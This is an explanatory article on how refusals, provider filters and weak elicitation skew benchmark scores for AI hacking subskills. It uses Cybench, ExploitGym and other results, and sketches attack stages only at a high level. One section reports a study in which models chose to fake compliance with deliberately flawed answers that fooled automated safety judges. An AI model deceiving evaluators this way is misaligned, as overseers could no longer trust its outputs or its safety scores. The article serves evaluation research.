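# How refusals and weak elicitation distort measured gaps in AI hacking skills

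## What does it mean to say that AI lags at some hacking skills?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and repair software. The same knowledge of code lets them carry out parts of a cyber attack, and both governments and the companies that build the models test how well they do it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests of more than 30 leading models over two years.

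The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, says that models are particularly good at finding flaws in publicly available code but lack the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. It also describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a hacking contest for high-school students, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals.

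People often summarize findings like these by saying that AI "lags" at some hacking skills. The measured gap depends partly on what the model can do, but also on what the model or its provider declined to do and how well the testers equipped it.

### The skills inside an attack

Security specialists usually divide an attack into successive stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (steering the compromised machine from outside) and actions on objectives, such as copying out data. Testers mostly score the underlying abilities, which do not match the stages one to one. An offensive subskill is one of these separable abilities.

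| Offensive subskill | Example | Usual kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker works out which machines a company runs and what software is on them. | Hacking puzzles, simulated networks |
| Finding a vulnerability | The attacker reads a program's source code and notices a missing check. | Hacking puzzles, real software with planted flaws |
| Triggering a known bug | The attacker reads a description of a flaw and builds a file that crashes the program. | Reproduction of known bugs |
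| Developing an exploit | The attacker turns that crash into the power to run commands. | Exploit benchmarks, hacking puzzles |
| Reverse engineering | The attacker works out what a program does without its source code. | Hacking puzzles |
| Evading detection | The attacker makes stolen data leave the network looking like ordinary web traffic. | Evasion exercises |
| Moving through a network | The attacker uses a password from one machine to log in to the next. | Simulated networks |

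The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), contained hacking exercises in which the model must recover a hidden string, the flag. AISI's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CTFs are easy to score. But one puzzle often requires several abilities at once, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) observe in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, so it is unclear from a failure which one the model lacked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists what its own CTFs leave out, including hardened real-world targets and persistence (keeping a foothold after the break-in).

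CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, gives the model a known flaw in real software and tests whether it can build an input that triggers the flaw. Such an input, called a proof of vulnerability, may crash the program but does not yet give an attacker control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a proof of vulnerability for each of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model must extend it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. Much of this is binary exploitation, which means turning a memory-safety bug in compiled software (a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not) into control of the program.

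Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test several hacking skills in one task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the model must steal data from a mock company's protected database. The 32 steps involve reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering, and the model is scored on how far it gets. AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and because the model starts with access to the network, they don't test its ability to break in.

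Benchmarks cover the listed subskills unevenly, so a missing score may mean only that nobody tested that subskill. Only five of the twelve benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compare include exploitation, and the four oldest of those five have at most 200 tasks each. By Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own count, none of their 100 test prompts covers initial access or movement through a network.

### Behind what?

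Subskill lag is how far a model's score on an offensive subskill trails either its general software engineering ability or its scores on other offensive subskills. The lag can differ between these two comparisons.

Software engineering is an obvious reference point because hacking ability seems to grow out of it. AISI sees cyber-attack skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, there should be a reason when a model programs very well but is bad at exploiting bugs.

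The comparison needs a common unit, and raw percentages don't work because a model can show more skill by scoring 40% on a hard test than 80% on an easy one. In ExploitGym, the highest achievable score is unknown because some of the 898 flaws may not be exploitable. Human working time is a better unit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months. For software tasks, AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the same quantity for programming. Leaving out any single model gives a cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it is not clear from these data that the two rates differ.

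That finding is about how fast abilities improve, though, and two abilities can improve at the same pace while one stays well behind. AISI also gives one figure for its whole suite, and a weak subskill can go unnoticed in an average.

AI can also lag at one offensive skill relative to others, as in Rodriguez and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. It solved 11 of 50 CTF challenges, succeeding on 40% of operational security tasks (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% of malware tasks, 11.11% of reconnaissance tasks and 6.25% of exploitation tasks. Exploitation therefore trailed operational security by about 34 percentage points, but the samples were tiny. If each challenge belongs to only one skill, the percentages imply that the model solved six of 15 operational security tasks, three of 10 malware tasks, one of 9 reconnaissance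 tasks and one of 16 exploitation tasks, so solving one more exploitation task would have doubled that score.

### What goes into a score

The model is only one part of the setup that a test measures. ExploitGym is a convenient example because Wang and colleagues describe their setup explicitly.

Learned refusals are part of the model itself, which declines certain requests because its developer trained it to. Provider filters are separate systems, run by the company that serves the model, that block requests or answers. Wang and colleagues got the filters switched off through trusted access programmes, which give approved security users a model with some or all provider filters relaxed (OpenAI and Anthropic each have one). They note that learned refusals stayed in place. They therefore tested something between the safeguarded model that the public gets and a helpful-only model, which developers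 train to follow instructions without learned refusals.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, also varies. Wang and colleagues paired GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's models with Claude Code, and allowed two hours and one attempt per task. Rodriguez and colleagues instead allowed 30 shell commands per challenge. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges.

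Finally, the measured success rate depends on the scoring rule. To succeed in ExploitGym, a model had to capture a flag, and a second AI system had to judge that it had used the intended bug and not an easier one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, and 120 of those counted as successes. Wang and colleagues could also turn software defences on or off, and their main results come from runs with them off. These defences are protections in the target's programs and operating system that make exploits harder, and they are separate from the safeguards on the AI model.

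### Would not, was not helped to, could not

A confound is something other than the quantity being measured that also affects the result, so that an observer cannot tell which of the two produced it. Suppose a girl who has forgotten her glasses sits a maths paper in small print and gets a poor mark. The mark is supposed to measure her maths, but it also reflects her eyesight. She might also have got a poor mark because she refused to sit the paper and handed it in blank, or because she had never learned the material. A teacher who sees only the mark cannot tell which of these happened.

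A low score on an offensive subskill has three possible explanations. A learned refusal or a provider's filter may have stopped the model from doing the task, the test may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model may lack the ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, budget, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtains and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 show such a gap. With a 2.5-million-token cap, the model succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in the narrow suite, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

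Wang and colleagues list refusal, misuse of tools, the limit of one attempt and the lack of specialised exploitation tools among the possible reasons for failures in their own data. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more generally that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the skill of the user. A model may refuse some tasks, run out of time on others and lack the skill for the rest, and its score combines all these failures.

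### Who needs to know which it was

A security team choosing between faster patching and better monitoring wants to know which parts of an attack AI makes easier. Rodriguez and colleagues designed their framework for that sort of decision. If exploit development scores low because a filter blocked it, the low score doesn't mean the team is safe from an attacker whose model has no filter. But if the team wants to use the public model on its own systems, the refusal is a real limit, because the team will run into it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses a model's separate capability areas to guide which defenders should get access to it, since a system good at spotting threats helps different people from one good at writing exploits.

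OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define capability levels at which a model calls for stronger safeguards, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists CTFs among the tests that can show whether a model has reached such a level. If safeguards made a model refuse tasks and its score fell below the threshold, the developer could wrongly conclude that the model didn't need those safeguards. Government testers often switch safeguards off for this reason. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that when AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared the Kimi K3 model with leading closed models in July 2026, they disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the scores do not show how those models perform for customers.

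Forecasters extend the trend in past scores. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Fixing a real weakness takes a better-trained model, but a weakness caused by a filter or poor tools can disappear suddenly with the model unchanged. A forecaster who mistakes that change for learning will overestimate how fast models are improving.

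### Uniform and uneven loss

A refusal or bad scaffold creates a false lag in a skill only if it lowers the score for that skill more than the scores for others. In the glasses example, small print on every paper lowers all the girl's marks, so maths need not look worse than history, but small print on the maths paper alone makes her look bad at maths.

Write the score a model could reach on subskill *i* as *a*, and the loss from refusals and weak elicitation as *d*. The test then shows *a* − *d*. Compare it with a reference skill *r*:

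measured lag = (*a*ᵣ − *a*ᵢ) + (*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵣ)

The measured lag between two skills is the real lag plus a false part, which appears when refusals and weak elicitation lower one score more than the other. If they lower every score by the same amount, the gaps between skills don't change.

Refusals tend to remove a share of attempts, not a fixed number of points, which complicates this a little. Some invented scores show how:

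| | Software engineering | Finding vulnerabilities | Developing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Model refuses a quarter of all tasks | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Model refuses a quarter of offensive tasks | 80 | 45 | 30 |
| Model refuses half of exploit tasks only | 80 | 60 | 20 |

When a quarter of all tasks are lost, exploit development still scores half as much as software engineering, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. When a quarter of the offensive tasks are lost and no others, the offensive scores stay in proportion to one another, but they all trail software engineering by more than they should. This second case is likely whenever someone compares hacking scores with programming scores, because ordinary programming benchmarks contain little that a model would refuse. The last row is the only one in which exploit development also looks falsely weak beside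 the other offensive subskills.

Testing every subskill under the same conditions can still lower some scores more than others. A token cap, for example, has no effect on a task that the model finishes in a few steps but may make it fail a long one. If exploit development takes longer than the other subskills, the cap alone would be enough to make the model look weak at it.

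## How does a refusal come to look like a lack of skill?

A model that refuses a hacking task usually gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. To tell the two apart, testers have to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. How well this works, from well to badly, depends on the kind of refusal.

### From blocked requests to useless answers

Provider filters produce the clearest cases because they can block a request before the model does anything. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from capture-the-flag hacking competitions. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused all 39 before using any tools and scored 0%. Kassianik and colleagues warn that this score reflects the filter and isn't evidence of zero ability. Readers who see only the 0% in a table of model scores miss that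 warning.

A model can also decline in its own words. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on separate stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a system. They classed an answer as a refusal when the model clearly didn't attempt the task, for instance when it declined to write an exploit or gave only general safety advice. A person reading such an answer will usually recognise it as a refusal, but a test that only runs the exploit records a failure because there is nothing to run.

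Other runs begin normally and break off later. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two hours to attack an Android app and submit one exploit, then replayed the exploit in a clean copy of the environment to see whether it broke any of the app's security rules. Two of the five agents, both running Anthropic models, hit provider blocks in 66 runs. In 51 of those runs the block was the last thing in the transcript, and in the other 15 the agent carried on. Eleven of the 66 succeeded anyway, because the agent had saved a working exploit before the block or finished one after it. A run cut short by a block may contain plenty of real work, which makes it easy to mistake for one where the agent ran out of ideas.

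It gets harder when the model never declines anything. Suppose a model studies a bug for ten minutes, reports that nobody could exploit it and stops. It may be right, or it may have missed the way in. Its safety training may also have made it less willing to keep looking, in which case the verdict is really a refusal. Testers using ExploitGym often can't settle this by checking the answer, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. Writing them all was too difficult. (The missing solutions do have one benefit: models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.)

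An early stop on its own is poor evidence of a refusal, because models that refuse nothing also stop early. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately weak services. Qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small open-weight model, declared the attack complete too soon in 52 runs. In 51 of these it had exploited one or two services and left the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up in eight runs after a scan suggested that the machine was down. Erdem, who had set up the weaknesses, knew that the models had more to find, and found no refusals in these logs.

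The hardest form of refusal to notice is an answer that looks compliant but is useless. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 80 models in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. In one experiment, they gave each model clearly harmful requests and explicitly let it choose whether to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a deliberately flawed answer. Many models chose to pretend. Grok 3 mini leaned towards faking and Grok 3 did not, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked. The researchers couldn't explain these differences. Neither switching a model's reasoning on or off nor its general tendency to lie accounted for them.

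In another experiment they instructed models to write flawed answers of this kind, then ran the answers through eight automated judges, the programs testers use to decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. The fakes fooled all eight, including StrongReject and HarmScore, which were built to separate willingness from accuracy. LlamaGuard did best, probably because it seldom labels anything harmful. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

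To check that errors were deliberate, Panfilov and colleagues rewrote maths problems around harmful themes and told the models to fake their answers. If a model solves the harmless version of a problem but gets the harmful version wrong, weak arithmetic is an unlikely cause. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that runs on a model's internal activations, to separate deliberate errors from correct answers. On QwQ-32B, the probe reached an F1 score of 96, where 100 would mean no misses and no false alarms. GPT-5 did equally well by reading QwQ-32B's written reasoning. Both methods were close to useless on the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. A probe also needs access to a model's internals, which only the developer can provide for closed models.

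Panfilov and colleagues judged written answers and ran no exploits, so their results don't show that any model has handed in a deliberately broken exploit. If one did, a judge that only read the exploit would credit it as working and overstate the model's skill. The exploit would fail in a test that ran it, and the model would look bad at exploit development.

PentestEval could have counted deliberately broken exploits as honest attempts. On average, 69% of the exploits that models wrote ran without syntax errors, but only 26% achieved the intended effect. Much of that difference looks like ordinary error. Yang and colleagues trace more than a third of exploit failures to models misreading pieces of sample code. They also gave Claude 3.7 the tightest limit on answer length of the nine models, which may have cut some of its scripts short. They take the low refusal rate as a sign that the failures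 were attempted but incorrect answers, but their check could only catch open refusals.

### Finding refusals in the logs

Phrase matching is the simplest way to detect a refusal. The software that Kassianik and colleagues used flags a turn as a refusal if it contains text, makes no tool call and matches a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. They call this a heuristic, and it can miss a refusal in unusual wording or flag a model that apologises for its own mistake or reports that it was unable to reach a server. A false alarm can lower the model's score, because the software ends the run at the first refusal it detects and scores whatever the model has produced by then. Ending the run also treats the refusal as final, but 15 runs in MobileCybench continued after a block.

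Zhang and colleagues first searched for broad terms such as "refused" and "sorry", but these also matched ordinary debugging text, such as the network error "Connection refused". They switched to the exact message that appears in Claude Code when the provider blocks a request. This search gives few false alarms but finds only that message. Two of the other agents, OpenCode with GPT-5.5 and with GLM-5.2, don't print a block message in the mode used for the tests. The researchers searched those transcripts for common openings of a refusal, such as "I can't help with", and found none.

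Some providers flag responses that their filter has stopped. Testers then don't have to guess from the wording whether a response was blocked, but the flag covers only what the provider chooses to label, and a model's own refusal in plain prose may not be flagged. The testers' software also has to interpret the flag correctly. Erdem's software misinterpreted it, with consequences described below.

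Reading the transcripts catches more refusals, if the transcripts exist. Zhang and colleagues made 500 runs and had transcripts for 471, since runs that time out or crash can leave none. Their count of refusals is therefore a minimum. The percentage of runs with a refusal could be too high or too low, because the missing runs might contain many refusals or none. Even with a transcript, a reader who can't exploit the bug can't easily tell whether the model was right to give up on it.

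The same detector can give different refusal counts depending on how it is applied. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues count a refusal only if the run failed and either its last turn matched the phrase list or a content filter intervened during the run. On their defensive benchmark, in which models investigate records of past attacks, they count a refusal if any part of the transcript matches. A model that objects once and then does the work would therefore raise the refusal rate on the defensive benchmark but not on Cybench.

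### The refusal rate that Erdem withdrew

An earlier draft of Erdem's study reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 42% of its runs. The software had labelled almost every error from Anthropic's servers as a refusal, including "overloaded", which means the servers are too busy to answer. Erdem later checked the full logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals, spread across 42 of Claude's 100 runs, were "overloaded" errors.

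Erdem gives several reasons to believe that the servers really were overloaded. The errors came back in about half a second, while Claude's successful answers took two to five seconds, so the requests probably never reached the model. Other developers reported the same error during the same hours. Once the servers recovered, four runs in a row with the same prompt had no errors. Erdem also points to a run in which Claude cooperated for four steps and hit the error on the fifth. That is weaker evidence, since a filter could react to what had built up in the conversation, but the identical messages and the public reports leave little doubt that the servers were overloaded.

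The server overload that the draft made look like caution also lowered Claude's score, so the score alone makes Claude look weak at hacking. If an error came in the first two steps, the software sent another request, but a later error ended the run. Thirty-nine runs ended before Claude had exploited all three services. Its success rate was 61%, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude exploited one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs but in only 54% of the remaining 50, as errors became more common. Erdem's counts also imply that Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without an overload error.

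After the correction, Erdem reports no refusals in any of the 400 runs. This finding is narrow because every run used the same task wording and the same easy target. The software would also have missed a refusal written in ordinary prose, so Erdem searched all 100 Claude logs for typical refusal phrases and found none.

### What to do with a refusal

Having found the refusals, testers still have to decide how to score them, and published studies differ.

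Kassianik and colleagues count refusals on Cybench as failures. They run each challenge three times and average the results, so a model that refuses once can score at most two thirds on that challenge. They also count errors on the provider's side as failures, including six MiniMax M3 runs lost to timeouts and similar errors. They aim to measure the model and its provider as a customer would encounter them, not what the model could do without the filter.

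Yang and colleagues rerun a refused task with the same input and leave the refusal out of the capability score. They also repeat failed calls to the provider, so that an outage like the one in Erdem's study doesn't count against the model. They saw only six refusals in 648 runs of the exploit-writing stages, so their handling of refusals hardly affected the results. It would matter far more for a model that refuses often. If reruns kept ending in refusals, the score would cover only the tasks the model attempted, which may be easier than the rest.

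Zhang and colleagues score each run by replaying its exploit, and they note any refusal beside the score. A run cut short by a block counts as a failure if it left no working exploit, while the eleven blocked runs that did leave one count as successes. They don't estimate what the two Claude agents would have scored without the blocks.

The choice of how to score refusals can matter a lot. Suppose a model takes 20 exploit tasks. It solves six, tries and fails at six, and refuses partway through the other eight, after already saving a working exploit in two of them. It scores 60% on programming tasks of similar difficulty, where it refuses nothing.

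| Treatment of the eight refused runs | Calculation | Exploit score | Lag behind programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 6 of 20 | 30% | 30 points |
| Keep each result and note the refusals | 8 of 20, with 8 refusals | 40% | 20 points |
| Leave them out | 6 of 12 | 50% | 10 points |

The transcripts are the same in every row, but the subskill lag is three times as large when testers count refusals as failures as when they leave them out. If testers reran the eight refused tasks instead of dropping them, the score would depend on the new attempts. If the model succeeded at the same rate as in the 12 unrefused runs, it would solve four of the eight, for a total of 10 of 20, or 50% again.

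None of these figures measures the model's ability, because six refused runs ended without an exploit and the model might have solved some of them. Its true score is between 8 of 20 (40%), if it would have failed all six, and 14 of 20 (70%), if it would have solved them all. Readers can work out that range only if the testers publish the number of refusals and how many of the refused runs succeeded.

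Testers can also use trusted access to prevent refusals, but this doesn't always remove the provider's blocks. All 66 blocked runs in MobileCybench came from an account that Anthropic had verified for security work, and Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary accounts to meet more refusals. Testers with trusted access therefore still need a rule for handling any remaining refusals.

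## How far can refusals lower a measured score?

Refusals can lower a score to zero, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on Cybench. Kassianik and colleagues recorded a refusal in all 117 attempts, three at each challenge, and the whole run cost $1.64.

Most models in the study lost less than that. The table splits each model's 117 attempts into those it solved, those it refused and those it failed in some other way. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026 and the other five models in July, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and scored every refusal as a failure. The counts of solved attempts come from the percentages they published.

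| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed without refusing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. It refused nothing, so its score needs no correction for refusals.

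GPT-5.6 Sol's result is odd, because Terra and Luna, smaller models from the same family, both beat it easily. Yet on the study's defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, Sol refused nothing and earned 91.4% of the points. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that Sol found several zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. A model that can do that should solve more than a tenth of a set of CTFs.

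Refusals also distort the cost figures. Sol appears to be the cheapest solver in the study, at $0.42 per solved challenge against $1.16 for GPT-5.5, because its 106 refusals cost almost nothing.

### The same three models two weeks later

On 23 July, Kassianik and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models on Cybench again. A few days earlier, their account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, a form of trusted access. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. This reversed the ranking of the three models.

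Kassianik and colleagues advise against crediting verification with all of Sol's 78-point gain, because they didn't run a controlled experiment. The date, the behaviour of OpenAI's servers and other things may have changed along with the account's status. The logs don't record that status, so the researchers had to supply it themselves.

Even so, refusals must account for most of Sol's change. In the first run, Sol solved all 11 attempts that didn't end in refusal, so the 91 extra solves in the second run correspond to attempts that did. If verification caused the change, most of Sol's refusals came from a provider filter, since verifying an account doesn't change the model's training.

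### From a refusal count to a range

Most published scores don't come with a second run, but a score and a refusal count are enough to work out some limits.

Let *s* be the share of all attempts that the model solved and *r* the share that it refused. Let *a* be the score it would have got in the same test, with the same tools and budget, if it had refused nothing. The attempts it didn't refuse keep their results, so they still contribute *s*. Of the refused attempts, the model would have solved some fraction *q*, which nobody observed. Then

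*a* = *s* + *q* × *r*

Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, *a* lies between *s* and *s* + *r*. If the model refuses a third of the attempts, this range covers a third of the scale.

To get a single number, testers have to guess *q*. The usual guess is that the model would have done as well on the refused attempts as on the others, where it solved *s* out of 1 − *r*. Putting *q* = *s*/(1 − *r*) into the equation gives

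*a* = *s* + *r* × *s*/(1 − *r*) = *s*/(1 − *r*)

This is the same as leaving the refusals out of the count. It is right only if the refused tasks are, on average, as hard for the model as the rest. The formula overestimates the score if they are harder and underestimates it if they are easier.

The share *r* must include only refusals that ended in failure. Otherwise, a run that hit a block and still succeeded would count twice in *s* + *r*. The Cybench refusal counts already meet this condition.

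The method can't estimate Fable 5's skill, because with *r* = 1 the range runs from 0% to 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Evidence of what the model can do has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 that block cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic tested the model with those safeguards set to block, they stopped all progress on the cyber tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was released to approved defenders without blocking. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber results, reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it. Because it is a different model, its score can't simply stand in for Fable 5's, but the score does make 0% look very unlikely as a measure of Fable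 5's skill.

### Checking the correction

The GPT-5.6 models allow a rough test of the formula, because each has a first run with a refusal count and a later run under a verified account.

| Model | Solved and refused, first run | Range for *a* | *s*/(1 − *r*) | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77 and 39 | 65.8% to 99.1% | 77 of 78, or 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Sol | 11 and 106 | 9.4% to 100% | 11 of 11, or 100% | 87.2% |
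| Luna | 93 and 10 | 79.5% to 88.0% | 93 of 107, or 86.9% | 72.6% |

For Terra and Sol, the later score falls inside the range but well short of the corrected figure. Sol's gap isn't very surprising, because its 100% comes from 11 attempts, and a model that solves 87.2% of its attempts would solve all 11 about one time in five. Luck can't explain Terra's gap in the same way, because a model with an 85.5% success rate would almost never solve 77 out of 78.

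Terra may have refused the harder tasks. If the later run reflects its real ability, it would have solved 23 of the 39 attempts it refused (59%), compared with 99% of those it answered. The formula's assumption would then be badly wrong.

Luna's later score is below the bottom of the range, which can't happen if only refusals changed. Removing refusals can only add solves, and Luna lost eight. Some of the drop may be luck. If every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, two runs of 117 would differ by eight or more about one time in five. But repeated attempts at one challenge tend to have the same result, so real runs should vary less. In Kassianik and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% in June and 76.2% in July.

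Results on the defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, make luck look even less likely. The three models had no refusals in their first runs, so verification had none to remove. Yet after verification Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra's from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna's from 83.7% to 71.2%. Something other than refusals probably made all the later runs worse.

If so, the correction may have been better than it looks. The corrected Cybench scores exceed the later ones by 13.2 points for Terra, 12.8 for Sol and 14.3 for Luna. The drops on BOTS v1 were 14.2, 12.6 and 12.5 points. A general decline of about 13 points would explain all six differences, even if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. The match is partly a coincidence of scales, since BOTS v1 deducts points for hints, and the share of questions that the models got right fell by only five to eight points. Even so, the match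 is reason enough not to treat the later runs as the true score or the formula as refuted. Comparing the runs challenge by challenge would help. If Terra's later failures were mostly on challenges that it had refused before, those challenges were harder, and if the failures were spread evenly, something else had made the model worse.

The refusal counts may also be too high. Sol and GPT-5.5 never failed without refusing, Terra did so once, and Luna did so 14 times. Terra, Sol and GPT-5.5 may simply be very good at CTFs, but phrase matching can also count a run as a refusal when the model worked for an hour and then reported that it was unable to find the flag. Counting such a failure as a refusal raises both the corrected score and the top of the range. If 10 of Terra's 39 refusals were failures of this kind, its corrected score would be 77 of 88, or 87.5%, which is close to the later score.

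The refusal counts of the later runs would settle some of this, but Kassianik and colleagues report only provider errors for those runs, and the GPT-5.6 models had none. Verification doesn't always remove every refusal, so the runs that scored 85.5% and 87.2% may include some too. If so, those scores are also lower bounds on ability.

### When the refused tasks are different

It is unclear whether the refused tasks in the Cybench study were harder than the others. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) had enough tasks to show a pattern. Its 1,632 tasks ask a model to predict how an environment, such as a database or a text game, would respond to an action, and none involve attacking anything. Anthropic's filters still stopped four Claude models 3,696 times, and the stated reason in 99.4% of those cases was a restriction on cyber content. Saban and colleagues counted these refusals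 using the provider's own flag.

They score refusals as failures and then show what happens without them. The upper limits in the last column are *s* + *r*.

| Model | Refused | Score | Score without refusals | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.4% | 44.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 44.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 36.6% | 62.6% |
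| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.8% | 87.5% |

Saban and colleagues warn that scores without refusals can't be compared across models, because each model is scored only on the questions it answered. These scores are probably too high, because the refused tasks seem to be harder than the rest. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 code tasks but only 11 of the 334 games tasks, and the 20 tested models had their highest average scores on games. Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused more often when the answer depended on information from more than 40 turns back, and every model does worse on those tasks.

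GlobeBench also shows that a cyber filter can lower scores on tasks far from hacking. If someone used its code tasks as the reference for general programming, the filter would lower the reference score too, and the measured subskill lag could be too small.

### Filters on and off

ExploitGym gives a more direct comparison. With the filters relaxed, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks, or 13.4%. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used default prompting, the agent made no progress towards an exploit in any run. In 88.2% of the runs, the filter blocked the agent before its first tool call. In the rest, an average of 4.4 requests got through, and the agent never moved beyond reconnaissance.

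The correction formula fails here. If only the runs with an immediate block count as refusals, *s* is 0 and *r* is 0.882, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0.118, which is still 0%. The remaining runs were not fair attempts, because the agent couldn't get through them either. The range of 0% to 88.2% does contain the answer, 13.4%, but the range alone doesn't show that the answer is so near the bottom.

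Refusals can lower a model's score by at most what it would score without them, so they can explain much larger gaps on easy tests than on hard ones. On Cybench, where GPT-5.6 Sol could solve most of the challenges, refusals lowered its score by roughly 78 points. ExploitGym is so hard that refusals lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 13 points, even though they took it to zero. The same limit applies to subskill lag, here the gap between a model's programming and hacking scores. Suppose a model scores 80% on programming tasks (an invented figure). If removing the filters raises its exploitation score from 0% to 13%, its lag shrinks only from 80 points to 67. If removing them raises its score on an easier hacking test from 9% to 87%, the lag disappears.

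The 120 solves are still a lower bound, because relaxing the filters doesn't remove learned refusals. Their effect can be small, however. Wang and colleagues counted 36 learned refusals from GPT-5.4, which solved 54 tasks, or 6.0%. Excluding the refusals raises its score to 6.3%, and solving all 36 refused tasks would have raised it only to 10.0%.

Refusal rates depend on the test as well as the model. GPT-5.5 refused 7 of 117 attempts on Cybench, two months before the account had any verification, but the default filters stopped it on every ExploitGym task. The refusal rate from one benchmark therefore can't be used to correct scores on another.

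### Reading a leaderboard

Public leaderboards mostly test public models, and a model with a strict filter can rank far below weaker ones. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) asks models to trigger bugs in open-source software and to patch them, and it counts refusals as failures. On 5 November 2026 it listed Claude Opus 5.5 twice. The model scored 74.58% and ranked 9th with access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Without that access, it scored 55.36% and ranked 40th out of 48, below several small and cheap models. Nearly half of the tasks involve patching, so the public score also understates how useful the verified model is for defence.

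GPT-6 Astra ranked 45th on the same list with 41.07%, although it came first on GlobeBench by more than 20 points. Its average run on CyberBench lasted about four minutes, compared with about twelve for GPT-6 Sol. Such short runs could mean that the model was often blocked early, but they could also mean that it worked fast and gave up quickly.

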